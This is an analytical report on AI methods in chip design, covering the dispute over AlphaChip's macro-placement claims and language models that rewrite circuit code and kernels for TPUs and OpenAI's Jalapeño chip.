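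| Block | Wire length, engineers (m) | Wire length, AlphaChip (m) | Change in wire length | Change in power | Change in area | Worst delay, engineers (ps) | Worst delay, AlphaChip (ps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.12 | 51.29 | +0.3% | −4.0% | +0.1% | 136 | 84 |
| 2 | 62.92 | 59.11 | −6.1% | −12.1% | −16.3% | 75 | 59 |
| 3 | 20.74 | 20.80 | +0.3% | −2.8% | −0.2% | 18 | 11 |
| 4 | 29.16 | 28.50 | −2.3% | +1.8% | −0.5% | 58 | 52 |
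| 5 | 37.99 | 36.59 | −3.7% | +1.5% | −0.6% | 107 | 68 |

The worst delay is how late the slowest signal arrives, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Later steps can usually correct delays of up to about 150 picoseconds.

AlphaChip's layouts had a shorter worst delay than the engineers' layouts on all five blocks. Over the five blocks together, they reduced wire length by 2.8% and power by 3.8%. Most of this came from block 2, and without it the reductions would be 1.3% and 0.9%. The sum of all the delays, which is not in the table, was higher in AlphaChip's layouts on three blocks. Horizontal congestion was higher on four, though always well below the limit of 1%. On most blocks the two sets of layouts were therefore about equally good.

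The comparison has some weaknesses. The engineers supplied their own measurements and may have used a slightly different version of the software. The measurements also predate detailed routing, the step that sets the exact path of each wire.

Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, a leading academic placement program. RePlAce needed less than an hour on one ordinary processor and produced shorter wires on three blocks, but Mirhoseini's team judged its layouts of blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable because of delays or congestion. Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, and *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reruns and extends earlier tests of that claim.

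### What "under six hours" covers

The paper's best-known claim is that AlphaChip produces a floorplan in under six hours. This covers fine-tuning the policy on one new block with 16 GPUs, which takes at most 96 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning often finishes sooner because training stops once the layouts no longer improve. Pre-training took 48 hours and 960 GPU-hours, but Google can reuse the pre-trained policy for many blocks.

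The six hours also exclude the work before and after macro placement. A synthesis tool has to produce the netlist first, and commercial software has to place the standard cells afterwards. Groeneveld, in slides from a 2022 conference on physical design, puts this last step at four to eight hours. In Google's first production runs, the whole process took eight hours on average. It included a search that could flip macros, which AlphaChip cannot do, and that shortened the wires by another 1.07%. Google later replaced this search with a method that takes a few minutes.

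Mirhoseini and colleagues compare the six hours with "months" of work by engineers, although they give "several weeks" for one of the blocks. Groeneveld doubts even a figure of six weeks. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the engineers' time includes many rounds of evaluating a layout, revising it and sometimes asking colleagues to change the RTL code, whereas the six hours cover a single run of AlphaChip on a finished netlist. If the commercial software finds a problem, the AlphaChip user may need several rounds too.

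### Use in TPUs and other chips

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) shows AlphaChip's record in production in two bar charts. Goldie gives the numbers, and *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) gives the tape-out dates.

| Chip | Tape-out | Blocks laid out by AlphaChip | Wire length compared with the engineers' layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
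| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | −3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | −4.5% |
| Trillium (sixth generation) | October 2022 | 25 | −6.2% |

The TPU team was slow to accept the layouts. AlphaChip often arranges the macros in a ring around the standard cells, and this unusual shape worried the engineers, so for TPU v4 they sent only one of its layouts to the outside company that does the detailed routing, along with their own layout of the same block. AlphaChip's layout met all the requirements and had slightly better measurements than theirs. For the next generation, they sent AlphaChip's layouts without a manual alternative.

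The use of AlphaChip's layouts in finished TPUs is stronger evidence than the five test blocks, because a bad layout there would cost Google a great deal of money. It shows that the layouts are good enough for leading chips. The wire-length figures are harder to interpret, because they come from Google and because AlphaChip's reward mostly measures wire length. A reduction in wire length doesn't guarantee an equal improvement in speed or power. The engineers also had good reason to keep their own layout wherever it was better. If they did, the average improvement over the blocks that used AlphaChip's layouts would be higher than the average over all blocks.

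A chip also contains wires outside these blocks. If the blocks AlphaChip laid out contained half of Trillium's wire length, for example, the 6.2% reduction would shorten the chip's total wire length by 3.1%.

Goldie reports that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, also uses AlphaChip layouts. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) describes the eighth generation, so Trillium's figures are now two generations old.

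Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, its general-purpose processor for data centres. The chip company MediaTek extended the method for its most advanced chips. Google DeepMind says this sped up development and improved power, performance and chip area, but its announcement gives no figures. In 2024, Google released a policy pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, which other companies can use as a starting point. But The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that the researchers recommend pre-training on one's own blocks.

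### How much of a chip project this can shorten

*Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) says that chips take years to design and that floorplanning by hand takes weeks or months. Floorplanning's share of the design time can be estimated only roughly from these figures. In a three-year project, six weeks of floorplanning would be about 4% of the time and three months about 8%. By Amdahl's law, even an instant floorplan would make the project only 1.04 to 1.09 times as fast.

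The real saving may be smaller, because several teams can lay out different blocks at once while others are still testing the RTL code. A faster floorplan brings the tape-out date forward only if the rest of the project is waiting for it. It doesn't shorten the choice of architecture, the writing and checking of RTL code, detailed routing or manufacturing. The commercial evaluation also remains, and if it takes the full 72 hours and AlphaChip takes six, the evaluation makes up 92% of each round.

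The saving in labour is easier to estimate. Mirhoseini and colleagues expect AlphaChip to save thousands of hours of work in each TPU generation. If that means 2,000 to 10,000 hours, it would be one to five years of work for one engineer, at roughly 2,000 hours a year, which is little for a project of this size. Goldie puts the total saving so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, but this includes opportunity cost, which depends heavily on assumptions about what Google would otherwise have done with the time.

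Fast floorplanning could have a larger effect on earlier design decisions. Changing a chip's architecture can improve it far more than rearranging its macros, but evaluating one architecture accurately used to take months, so designers could compare only a few. The pre-trained policy produces a layout in less than a second, so designers could screen many architectures roughly and fine-tune layouts for the best ones. Mirhoseini and colleagues propose this use but did not test it.

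## The dispute over AlphaChip's results

Google compared AlphaChip's layouts mostly with those of its own engineers, but other programs have placed macros for decades. If one of those programs would have produced an equally good layout from the same netlist, the gain comes mostly from automation in general rather than from reinforcement learning. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether AlphaChip beats simulated annealing, academic placers, commercial software and human experts under equal conditions.

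### The competing methods

Simulated annealing starts from a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. At T = 0.005, a change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of being kept, and at T = 0.001 the chance is 0.7%. The search can therefore escape from a mediocre arrangement early on, but accepts almost nothing except improvements near the end. It needs no training data. It can also move any macro again, whereas AlphaChip cannot change a macro's position until the layout is complete. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and one of AlphaChip's main critics, writes in *The False Dawn* (2023) that simulated annealing dominated chip placement until the mid-1990s.

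RePlAce, the academic program in Google's original comparison, treats components as electric charges that repel each other and moves them all at once. Cadence, a large vendor of chip-design software, sells Concurrent Macro Placer, which positions macros and standard cells at the same time.

### Google's internal study

The first challenge came from inside Google. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager whose job included evaluating the project, worked with colleagues and outside researchers on the manuscript *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. They argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of simulated annealing. Their own version had two additional kinds of move, a better starting layout and the same computing resources as AlphaChip.

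Markov (2024) summarises the results in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. On 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits, the improved annealing usually reached a lower cost than AlphaChip in less time, although both used AlphaChip's own cost function. AlphaChip did especially badly on the IBM circuits, where its estimated wire length was roughly 20% greater. For one of them, ibm10, it was 44.1 units, compared with 27.5 for RePlAce. Markov blames the coarse grid, which forces small macros apart.

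A review committee at Google refused to let the group publish. Goldie and colleagues quote the committee's finding that the experiments did not support the manuscript's claims. They had also given the committee short scripts that made AlphaChip do much better than in the manuscript and beat the improved annealing. Chatterjee alleged in court that subordinates of Jeff Dean, a senior author of the AlphaChip paper, chaired the committee. Two groups with access to the same internal code reported opposite results on TPU blocks, and nobody outside Google can repeat either experiment.

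The results on public circuits are easier to check. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports average wire lengths for 18 chip designs, compiled by Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University. With RePlAce's wire length set to 1, simulated annealing averaged 1.17 and Google's method 1.35. Madden took the figures for Google's method from researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who had run Google's released code.

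### The 2023 test at UC San Diego

Google released that code in January 2022 as Circuit Training. The release omitted the TPU blocks and the annealing program, and supplied two components only in compiled form, which outsiders can run but not read. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), worked out what these components did and rewrote them. They then built three open-source designs, each in two chip technologies, and compared AlphaChip with annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's tool and human experts.

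A team that tested AlphaChip concluded that experts and simulated annealing beat it in most cases, Communications of the ACM reported in 2023. Goldie and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, replied that the team had run a crippled version of it. They also pointed out that even this version beat RePlAce, which produced no layout for two of the six test cases.

Few of the people involved are neutral. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own work. Andrew Kahng, who led the UC San Diego work with Chung-Kuan Cheng, helped develop RePlAce and supervised Markov's doctorate. But he had also reviewed the AlphaChip paper for *Nature* and written an admiring accompanying article, so he did not start out as an opponent.

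### Routed wire lengths

The UC San Diego team then repeated the study with more computing power, newer chip technology and the pre-trained policy that Google had released in 2024. An engineering journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review. For every layout, Cadence's software placed the standard cells, routed all the wires and measured the result, so the comparison doesn't depend on an estimate of wire length.

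On the 45-nanometre version of Ariane, the open-source processor that Google had also used, total wire length was 4.65 metres for AlphaChip trained from scratch and 5.00 metres for AlphaChip with Google's pre-trained policy. It was 4.68 metres for the human expert, 4.06 for Cadence's tool and 3.98 for simulated annealing. The table shows wire length in all nine cases, where pre-trained AlphaChip is set to 100 and lower numbers are better.

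| Design | Technology | AlphaChip from scratch | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (133 macros) | 45 nm | 93 | 80 | 103 | 81 | 94 |
| | 12 nm | 102 | 89 | 102 | 84 | 104 |
| | 7 nm | 101 | 87 | 90 | 83 | 116 |
| BlackParrot (220 macros) | 45 nm | 144 | 87 | 81 | 70 | 78 |
| | 12 nm | 119 | 87 | 75 | 66 | 71 |
| | 7 nm | 128 | 82 | 76 | 69 | 73 |
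| MemPool Group (324 macros) | 45 nm | 106 | 102 | 101 | 91 | 96 |
| | 12 nm | 111 | 102 | 98 | 86 | 93 |
| | 7 nm | training failed | 99 | 96 | 85 | 90 |

Cadence's tool used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in all nine cases, by 21% on average. Simulated annealing and the human experts each used less wire than AlphaChip in seven cases, and RePlAce did in six. Their average margins were all about 10%.

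Shorter wires made less difference to power. On the 12-nanometre BlackParrot, Cadence's layout had 34% less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 5% less power, and on the 45-nanometre Ariane it used 2% more power despite its shorter wires. On timing, AlphaChip had a smaller sum of signal delays than annealing in five of the nine cases (the text of the paper says six), but the human experts had a smaller sum than pre-trained AlphaChip in all nine. Individual timing results are noisy. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the sum ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

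AlphaChip was also by far the slowest method. For the 45-nanometre BlackParrot:

- pre-trained AlphaChip took 64 hours on eight GPUs and 576 processor threads;
- annealing took 11 hours on 80 threads;
- Cadence's tool took 20 minutes on eight threads;
- RePlAce took 19 minutes on one thread.

At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. Both sums are trivial in a chip project, but the time each run takes matters more, because engineers often change a design and have to place it again.

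### The proxy objective

AlphaChip's cost function may partly explain its poor results on wire length. In the 2021 paper, wire length made up almost 90% of the penalty. The UC San Diego team used the weights in Google's released code, adjusted on the advice of Google engineers. These weights count density and congestion 50 times as heavily as those in the paper. With them, wire length made up only about 12% of the penalty on the 45-nanometre Ariane, so AlphaChip could improve its score far more by spreading components out than by shortening wires.

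Simulated annealing used the same cost function as AlphaChip and still usually produced shorter wires, so the comparison between those two is fair. Cadence's tool and the human experts were not limited by that cost function, so their lead over AlphaChip reflects the cost function as well as AlphaChip's search method.

The results for MemPool Group, the largest of the three designs, show how much the cost function matters. AlphaChip achieved the lowest cost of any method in all three technologies. On the 45-nanometre version, its cost was 1.11, compared with 1.58 for Cadence's layout and 1.72 for the expert's, but both of those layouts had shorter wires and a smaller sum of delays.

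Cheng and colleagues tested the link directly on 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane. If one picks two of these layouts at random, the one with the lower cost has the shorter wires about 70% of the time, which is useful though far from perfect. It has the better worst delay only about 53% of the time, hardly more than a coin toss. (These percentages follow from rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.05.)

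Goldie and colleagues argue that a weak link is normal in machine learning. Language models, for example, learn to predict the next word, which is only loosely related to being useful. They had also objected to an earlier version of the test because it covered only low-cost layouts, leaving out most of the range. However, AlphaChip has to choose among low-cost layouts at the end of a run, and finding a still lower cost seems unlikely to improve the timing of the finished chip.

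### The objections and what became of them

Goldie and colleagues consider the lack of pre-training the worst flaw of the 2023 study, and compare it to judging AlphaGo by a version that has never seen a game of Go. The UC San Diego team answered that Google had not released the 20 TPU blocks or the code for pre-training. Goldie and colleagues dispute the point about the code, saying that pre-training only means running the same program on several blocks.

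In a new test using the released policy, pre-training shortened the wires by 16–31% on BlackParrot but lengthened them by 7% on the 45-nanometre Ariane. It also let AlphaChip handle a block with 532 macros, on which training from scratch failed. But pre-training did not clearly save time on Ariane, whereas Google had reported that a policy without it needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one achieved in six.

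Cheng and colleagues got worse results when they did their own pre-training, on altered copies of a single design, than when they used Google's policy. A company that pre-trained on 20 varied blocks of its own might do better, but nobody has tested this publicly.

The 2023 study used less computing power than Google had, with 26 processes collecting practice layouts instead of 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16. For the new study, the team raised the number of processes to 256. They kept eight GPUs because Google researchers had recommended that set-up in a follow-up paper and had found that extra collecting processes only save time. The best evidence that the team ran AlphaChip properly is their result on Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane. Their runs reached a cost of 0.77 from scratch and 0.76 with pre-training, slightly better than the 0.79 of Google's best published run.

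Goldie and colleagues showed from the team's own plots that training had stopped before levelling off on all four blocks with available plots. The team then doubled the length of training to 400 rounds and restarted failed runs at least twice, but some still failed. When two runs had the same settings on the same machine, one could learn normally while the other learned nothing. These failures count against AlphaChip as a practical tool, though Google's engineers may know how to avoid them.

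One objection to the 2023 study is that it used old chip technology. Engineers name chip technologies after a nominal feature size, and smaller numbers are newer. The study used 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google had developed AlphaChip for 7 nanometres and below, where congestion becomes a problem at lower densities. Markov replies that estimated wire length scales with chip size, so a method that is bad at shortening wires will be bad at it in any technology. The new study included 7-nanometre designs, and the overall results stayed the same.

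These tests have limits. Three of the designs use a 7-nanometre technology that academics developed for research. On Google's own version of Ariane, the team could only estimate the wire length because Google's files lack the information needed for routing. By that estimate, annealing's layout had 14% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's, and Cadence's had 21% less.

**Initial placements.** To balance the clusters of standard cells, Google used rough positions from commercial software, a step that the 2021 paper did not mention. Markov considers this a serious omission because the 2023 study found that good starting positions improved key results by 7–10%. Goldie and colleagues reply that the 2023 researchers produced useless clusters by piling all the components onto a single point. When Goldie's team left the step out on one TPU block, the wires became 0.8% shorter.

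A reader commented under the *Updates Spark Uproar* article that that block was a weak test, because it was so sparsely filled that a bad layout was unlikely. But in the new UC San Diego experiments on the 7-nanometre Ariane, AlphaChip's wires were 3–7% shorter without the commercial positions than with them, which supports Google on this point. The original paper should have described the step, but the step doesn't seem to explain AlphaChip's results.

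Most of the test blocks in the 2021 paper were parts of TPUs, whose designs Google does not share. Goldie and colleagues point to the public Ariane design and to a follow-up paper that used circuits from a 2015 research contest, but Markov notes that those circuits contain only a few macros each. Goldie and colleagues say they, in turn, asked the UC San Diego team more than ten times for the netlists behind the 2023 results, without success. The team has since published its data and scripts, though the 12-nanometre technology remains confidential. It reports that one of the journal's reviewers and several other researchers reproduced the annealing results.

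### Google's comparison with commercial tools

Google also has evidence in AlphaChip's favour. In May 2020, its engineers compared AlphaChip with two leading commercial placers and with human experts on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat the other on 15, lost on one and tied on four. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts.

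The test was well designed, with more blocks than the 2021 paper and judges who could not favour their own side. But Goldie and colleagues give only these totals. They don't name the two tools, and they say the vendors' licences forbid publishing the comparison.

They also suggest that Cadence may have improved its tool since the AlphaChip paper, perhaps by building on their work. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran three versions on the 7-nanometre Ariane, beginning with version 19.1, which predates the paper. Even that version's layout needed 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's, so later improvements can't explain the difference on this design.

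Both sets of results could be correct. Google pre-trained AlphaChip on TPU blocks, chose the cost function's weights to suit them and had staff who knew how to run it. The UC San Diego team used unfamiliar designs and the public code. AlphaChip may well be strong on blocks that resemble its training data and weak on others. Markov goes further and suspects that the blocks used for pre-training were too similar to those used for testing. Goldie and colleagues deny this and say that he offers no evidence.

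### Journals and courts

*Nature* added an editor's note to the AlphaChip paper on 20 September 2023, telling readers that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. The next day, *Nature* recorded the retraction of Kahng's accompanying article. According to the retraction notice, he had changed his assessment after new information about Google's methods became available. The AlphaChip paper was never retracted.

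The investigation ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues say an editor wrote to them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors, which described the initial placements and introduced the name AlphaChip. Markov says the addendum left his main concerns unanswered.

Markov's own article appeared in November 2024 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. In it, he compares the findings of the two critical studies and accuses the AlphaChip team of selective and misleading reporting. Goldie and colleagues reject the accusation as baseless. They also object that Markov presented *Stronger Baselines* as independent evidence without disclosing that he was one of its authors, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The ACM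 has since placed an expression of concern on the article and is investigating its content and the transparency of its disclosures. The notice, which was still there in 2026, is a warning and does not settle whether the article is right. The measurements in the updated UC San Diego study do not depend on the article.

Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued for wrongful termination that May. In the Ortiz Law Office's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), he alleges that he lost his job for exposing fraudulent claims about the chip-design method. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee had said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. In July 2023, a California judge refused to dismiss the case, as Bloomberg and The Star both reported under the headline *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower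 Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The judge decided only that Chatterjee had described his retaliation claim well enough for the case to continue. He and Google settled in May 2024, so no court has ruled on whether the research was sound.

### Production use, saved time and the best alternative

Much of the argument runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The evidence that AlphaChip works in production is strong. Google has manufactured several generations of TPUs with AlphaChip layouts, and even Markov does not claim that these chips are faulty. He suggests that Google may have been "dogfooding", or using its own product out of loyalty, on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and far more important to Google than a research paper. Their argument is convincing, but the TPU team may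 never have seen a well-tuned annealing program's results on the same blocks.

AlphaChip plausibly saves engineers time compared with placing macros by hand, but the evidence is thin because Google has not published how many hours its engineers spent on each block. The human experts in the UC San Diego study needed less than 12 hours per design, though an engineer on a real chip has to satisfy more constraints. Cadence's tool also avoids manual placement, and finishes in minutes. But Google's engineers still arranged macros by hand in 2020 even though they had commercial placers, which suggests that they found the automatic layouts inadequate. To measure the saving, a company could assign similar blocks at random to engineers with and without AlphaChip and record the hours until each block passes its final checks.

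The public evidence is against the claim that AlphaChip beats the best alternative. On public designs, AlphaChip lost to Cadence's tool on wire length every time and usually lost to annealing, even after the researchers dealt with most of Google's objections. The only strong evidence in its favour is the blind study, which outsiders cannot examine. AlphaChip may still have been the best method for TPU blocks in 2020.

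A public contest could settle the dispute. A neutral organiser would collect perhaps 20 unpublished blocks in recent technology from several companies, with many macros of different sizes. Each team would run its own method, to avoid complaints about bad reproductions, and could pre-train on any other blocks. The organiser would then route every layout with the same commercial software and compare power, timing and wire length, using weights announced in advance. Several runs per block would show how much of each difference was noise, and the teams would report their computing time, including pre-training.

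Such a contest is now easier to arrange because Cadence and Synopsys have relaxed their rules since 2022. This allowed the UC San Diego team to publish its scripts and its results with Cadence's tool. Researchers have long held contests on designs supplied by industry, and according to Markov, no reinforcement-learning method reached the top five in one held in 2023. In December 2024, James Larus, the editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical response for peer review. Google has still not published results for AlphaChip on modern public designs with many macros of different sizes.

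## Language models that rewrite circuit designs

AlphaChip arranges the parts of a circuit but doesn't change the circuit itself. A language model can work earlier in the design process, rewriting the register-transfer level (RTL) code so that the chip needs fewer or smaller components. Small reductions add up on an AI chip because it contains many copies of the same adders and multipliers.

### Rewriting a circuit and proving that it still works

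RTL code looks much like an ordinary program, but it describes registers, which store bits, and the logic between them. Suppose a circuit adds four numbers between 0 and 15, and the engineer has reserved 8 bits for the result:

`wire [7:0] sum = a + b + c + d;`

The sum can never exceed 60, and 6 bits can hold any number up to 63, so the top two bits are always 0. A model can change `[7:0]` to `[5:0]`, which shrinks the adder and everything downstream that stores or processes the sum.

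Cutting the sum to 5 bits would be a mistake, since 5 bits only go up to 31. The circuit would turn 15 + 15 + 2 + 0 into 0, but it would still give the right answer for 56% of inputs. A few random tests would reveal this error, but many circuits go wrong only on very rare inputs. This circuit has 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years.

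Engineers therefore use a program called an equivalence checker. It feeds the same inputs to the old and new circuits and adds a comparison that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A solver then reasons about the logic, instead of trying inputs one at a time, to look for an input that produces a 1. It either finds such an input, for example 15, 15, 2 and 0, or proves that none exists.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the rest of the chip never sends this circuit a number above 7, the sum is at most 28 and 5 bits are enough after all. The checker will accept the 5-bit version if an engineer adds this limit as an assumption, but if the engineer is wrong about the limit, the chip will miscalculate. The checker also has to allow for changes in timing, such as a result that arrives one clock cycle earlier, and so do the neighbouring circuits.

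A candidate that passes the correctness test goes to the synthesis tool, which builds it from the chip factory's library of standard cells. The library lists the size, power use and delay of every cell, so the tool can estimate power, performance and area (PPA). The estimate is a proxy objective because the wire lengths are not yet known. But the search loop still has a strict test of correctness and an automatic score, so a language model can try many rewrites without supervision.

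Synthesis tools already make many improvements, and most would remove the two useless bits in the example. But they usually keep the engineer's number formats and the overall method of calculation. A language model can propose a different method, or move work from one clock cycle to another.

### PrefixRL

Engineers at Nvidia had used reinforcement learning to automate one narrow part of this work, the design of adders, which are circuits that add two numbers. The simplest adder carries from right to left, as people do by hand, so in a 64-bit adder the last bit may have to wait for 63 carries. A faster adder works out whether each pair of neighbouring bits will produce a carry or pass one on, then does the same for groups of four, eight and so on, covering 64 bits in six rounds. Engineers can combine the groups in a huge number of ways, and an arrangement with fewer rounds usually needs more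 cells or longer wires.

PrefixRL searches these arrangements by adding or removing one combining step at a time. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, it receives a reward for circuits that meet the timing limit while using little area and power. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, called the results "bizarre" and 20–30% better than human designs. A 64-bit adder designed by PrefixRL takes up 25% less area than an equivalent one from standard design tools.

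Every circuit that PrefixRL can produce adds correctly, but people had to define the permitted steps, and those steps work only for adders and closely related circuits. A language model can edit any RTL code, but its edits can break the code, so the equivalence checker matters much more.

### AlphaEvolve's edit to a TPU circuit

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the code for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of Google's TPU. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

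The synthesis tools made the same improvement independently. The finished chip would probably have been about the same without AlphaEvolve, which mainly gave the engineers cleaner code earlier. A fair baseline for any RTL rewrite is the old code after the synthesis tool has optimized it.

### Jalapeño's arithmetic units

OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom. It is an inference chip, which runs trained models to answer requests. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes how the company's models changed the chip's circuits. The work began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, according to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

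The models changed the chip's matrix unit, which multiplies matrices, and its vector unit, which handles simpler operations on lists of numbers. In the vector unit, they adjusted adders, multipliers, the logic that converts between number formats, and the division of work between clock cycles. In the matrix unit, they redesigned the circuits for floating-point arithmetic and for low-precision dot products (multiplying two lists of numbers pairwise and adding the results).

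One rewritten multiplier needed about 15% less standard-cell area and took one clock cycle instead of two. Finishing in one cycle can save time and the registers that a two-cycle circuit needs to hold the half-finished calculation. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still took two cycles. Overall, OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and about 10% in the matrix unit. The company says tests of the manufactured chips confirmed the improvements.

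In August, OpenAI had given the research firm SemiAnalysis a lower figure for the vector unit, 8%, and the same 10% for the matrix unit. The two sets of figures may measure different things. Standard-cell area excludes memories and other large components, so a 13% cut in cell area would be an 8% cut in the whole vector unit if cells filled about 62% of it. The matrix unit would have to consist almost entirely of cells for both measures to give 10%, which is plausible. Alternatively, OpenAI may have found more savings or revised its estimate.

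The baseline is the version that OpenAI's engineers had before the models changed it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that people had already optimised these components and that designers would have needed weeks to find the same changes (Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes the interview). But a new team on a tight schedule has less time to optimise an adder than Nvidia or Google has had over many generations of chips, so the 10–13% may be more than the same models would save on a mature design.

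### Nine months or sixteen

When OpenAI (2026) announced its Jalapeño chip in June 2026, it wrote that the chip had gone "from design to production in nine months" and credited its own models with speeding this up. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, which Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) wrote for SemiAnalysis, puts the development time at about 16 months.

Both figures end at tape-out in November 2025, but they start from different points. Shan and colleagues count from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. OpenAI counts from what it calls the initial design, which means the first RTL code, according to ServeTheHome's (2026) report on a talk by the chip's designers. Nine months before tape-out is February 2025, which also fits the reported use of GPT-4o from early that year. The team therefore spent roughly seven months on hiring and early planning before it wrote any RTL.

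The word "production" in the June announcement is misleading. OpenAI plans to begin deploying the chip by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually over 2027. The first deployment would come about two and a half years after the first hiring, and large volumes would take longer.

Both figures are very short for a leading AI chip, and Shan and colleagues take them as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. They also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic design decisions and an unusually good team. OpenAI says its models helped engineers explore alternatives and shortened the rounds of designing, measuring and verifying, but it has not estimated how long the project would have taken without them, so it is unclear how many months AI saved.

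### AI's share of the efficiency

Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems OpenAI compared it with. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives the results for three public models, in tokens per second for each kilowatt of rated chip power:

| Model | Nvidia system | Nvidia | Jalapeño | Ratio |
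|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 44,960 | 85,448 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 11,781 | 19,641 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 11,862 | 18,195 | 1.5 |

The rewritten circuits can't account for most of this gain. Suppose the arithmetic in the vector and matrix units used half of the chip's power, and that its power use fell in proportion to its area, by 10–13%. The whole chip would then use 5–6.5% less power and do 5–7% more work per watt. Even if the arithmetic used all of the chip's power, the gain would be only 11–15%, far less than the 50–90% in the table. Power use could have fallen somewhat more than area, since Shan and colleagues report that the rewritten blocks also used less power than the originals, but it would have to have fallen far more to explain the gains in the table.

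OpenAI attributes the gains to designing the chip, memory, network and software together. Moving data uses a lot of energy, so each group of cores in Jalapeño has its own nearby portion of the memory and rarely needs data from elsewhere. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* also begins its analysis with how close data is kept to the cores. Shan and colleagues add that the chip's internal network and memory system are simpler than those in Nvidia's and Google's chips, which saves a great deal of power. People may have used AI to explore some of these design choices too, but OpenAI has not published a figure for that.

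The comparison with Nvidia's Blackwell systems (GB200 and GB300) also favours Jalapeño, because Jalapeño uses HBM4, a newer type of memory than theirs. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's Rubin, which also has HBM4, a fairer comparison. Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than the best public Rubin results, though the two were about level on cost. OpenAI supplied all the numbers for Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run its full set of tests.

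### AI-written kernels for Jalapeño

A new chip also needs new kernels. OpenAI's team used its coding agent Codex to write them, and within two months had the three models in the table running, although none of the three had been in the original plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those OpenAI's experts had written.

This range is largely unrelated to the similar range of 1.5 to 1.9 for work per watt. The kernel figure compares two programs on the same chip, and only for some attention and mixture-of-experts blocks. OpenAI does not give these blocks' share of the running time. If it were 60%, for example, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.25 to 1.36 times for the whole model.

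The human baseline may have been easy to beat. Working chips had been available to OpenAI's engineers for only about three months, and throughput at some settings more than doubled in under two weeks while SemiAnalysis was following the work, so the software was still far from its limit. On Nvidia's chips, where experts have tuned kernels for years, AlphaEvolve's gain on FlashAttention was 32%.

The benchmark results depended partly on AI-written kernels, so AI contributed more to the work per watt than the circuit savings alone. OpenAI could measure the kernels' contribution by running the same models on the same chip with only human-written kernels.

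Candidate kernels are easy to evaluate because OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, and the company can then time the promising ones on real chips. Each kernel must also pass correctness checks. Shan and colleagues also confirmed that all three models did as well on a set of school mathematics problems when running on the chip as when running on Nvidia's hardware.

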